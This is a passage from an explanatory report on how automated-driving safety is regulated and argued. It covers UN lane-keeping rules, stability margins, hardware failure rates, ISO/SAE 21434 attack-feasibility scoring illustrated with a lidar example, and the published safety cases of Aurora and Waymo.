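The published accounts of the UN texts mention no required stability margin. At the UN forum's March 2026 session, Japan's representative said that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A required phase margin would be a pass/fail criterion. None of the other documents in the table of standards sets a numerical margin.

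UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to stay in its lane and aim for a stable lateral position. Here "stable" means that the car does not wander and confuse other drivers. A control loop could meet this requirement on the test track and still oscillate if 50 milliseconds of delay were added.

Engineers often cite aviation as a contrast, and Junnarkar and colleagues write that gain and phase margins are part of US aviation regulations. At least one important rule is less precise than this suggests. Section 25.629 of the US airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes, which covers flutter (a self-sustaining vibration of the structure in the airflow), requires "a proper margin of stability" at all speeds up to the design dive speed but gives no gain or phase figure. Engineers find figures in supporting documents such as the US military specification MIL-F-9490D, which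 generally requires a gain margin of a factor of two and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

A similar number for steering loops would be easy to check and would identify cars that tolerate little delay. It would not work for large end-to-end networks, because nobody can calculate their phase margin. The UN group's mandate requires its proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. A closed-track test that adds a known delay to the steering command would meet both conditions, since it works with any controller.

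The result would apply only to the tested combination of driving system and vehicle. This limit matters for a British proposal to consider approving driving systems as separate units that suppliers could sell to several carmakers. The proposal includes validation in the vehicle, where a delay test would naturally fit.

### Failure rates and attackers

Safety engineers can state a target as a failure rate because worn or defective components fail at random. For its most demanding level, ISO 26262 suggests a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. The Korea Herald cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove ten hours a day and failed at exactly the target rate, the fleet would have about one such failure every 3.4 years. A fleet of three million cars, the top of the agency's forecast for 2035,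 would have about 110 a year.

The risk from an attack is also a product of probabilities: that someone attempts it, that the attempt succeeds, and that success causes harm. Experiments can estimate the last two for the attacks they include. Nobody can measure a stable probability of an attempt, because a period without attacks is weak evidence about whether one will come the next day. That probability also depends on the defence, since attackers may prefer the least protected car.

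An attacker also removes a common reason for accepting a fault, which is that it is dangerous only in rare driving situations. ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by how often such situations occur. If a steering fault causes harm only on wet bends, which make up 1 percent of driving time, a brief random fault has a 1 percent chance of happening there, but an attacker can wait until the car reaches a wet bend before causing the fault.

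The benchmark of a competent and careful human driver does not solve this problem. It makes sense for a confusing patch of tar, because human drivers misread roads too. But people do not use satellite signals or lidar to stay in their lane, so there is no human error rate to compare with the system's error rate when either is attacked.

### Attack-feasibility ratings

ISO/SAE 21434 replaces the missing frequency with a rating of how feasible an attack is. One method, in an annex to the standard, assigns points for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment that the attacker needs. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An analyst might score an attack on a lidar as follows, before and after somebody publishes a cheaper method:

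| Requirement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Custom-built: 7 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 21 (low) | 12 (high) |

The analyst combines the feasibility rating with a rating of the attack's impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The manufacturer then decides whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk.

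In this example, the rating moves from low to high although the car has not changed, so a "low" rating may become outdated overnight. The rating also measures the effort an attack takes instead of its likelihood, which depends too on what attackers would gain and what resources they have. In addition, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that tables combining coarse ratings can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

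The impact rating is also hard to support with published research. Curran and colleagues found that some studies count an attack as successful if the network misclassifies an object, while others require the attack to evade a particular defence. They conclude that such differences make it impossible to compare the impact of new attacks.

The main argument for the rating is that engineers have to decide which weaknesses to fix first, and they can estimate the effort an attack would take. An invented attack frequency would look more precise but have no better basis. The standard also expects manufacturers to revise their analyses when new information appears. UN Regulation 155 legally requires manufacturers to monitor for attacks and to build in the means to analyse attempted ones afterwards. The resulting records could help investigators distinguish falsified lidar data from an ordinary perception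 failure.

This defence is convincing for setting priorities, but the rating cannot replace a premise in a proof. The lane-keeping argument holds only if the position error is at most 0.30 metres, and a "low feasibility" rating does not limit the error if the attack succeeds. A careful safety case would give the rating as the reason for excluding an attack from the guarantee, and would name the check that could detect that attack.

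### Safety cases that developers have published

Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in Texas, published a safety case framework in 2021. Its main claim is that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five supporting claims are that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Lane keeping in normal traffic belongs mainly under "proficient" and deliberate misuse under "resilient". The position error bound and the authenticity it depends on would therefore fall under different claims, so the safety case needs an explicit link between them.

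Waymo described its approach in a 2023 paper whose central claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo groups hazards by whether they arise from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or its operation in service, and treats the safety case as something to update as evidence accumulates. Neither publication gives a stability margin or a position error bound for a steering loop, so outsiders can examine the structure of the argument but not the calculation that would support a claim about lane keeping.

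A safety case can also become paperwork that confirms what its writers already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. UL 4600 addresses this risk by requiring independent assessment. For the lane-keeping argument, an assessor could begin by giving one position source a false offset of 0.9 metres and checking whether the car raises an alarm before it reaches the line.
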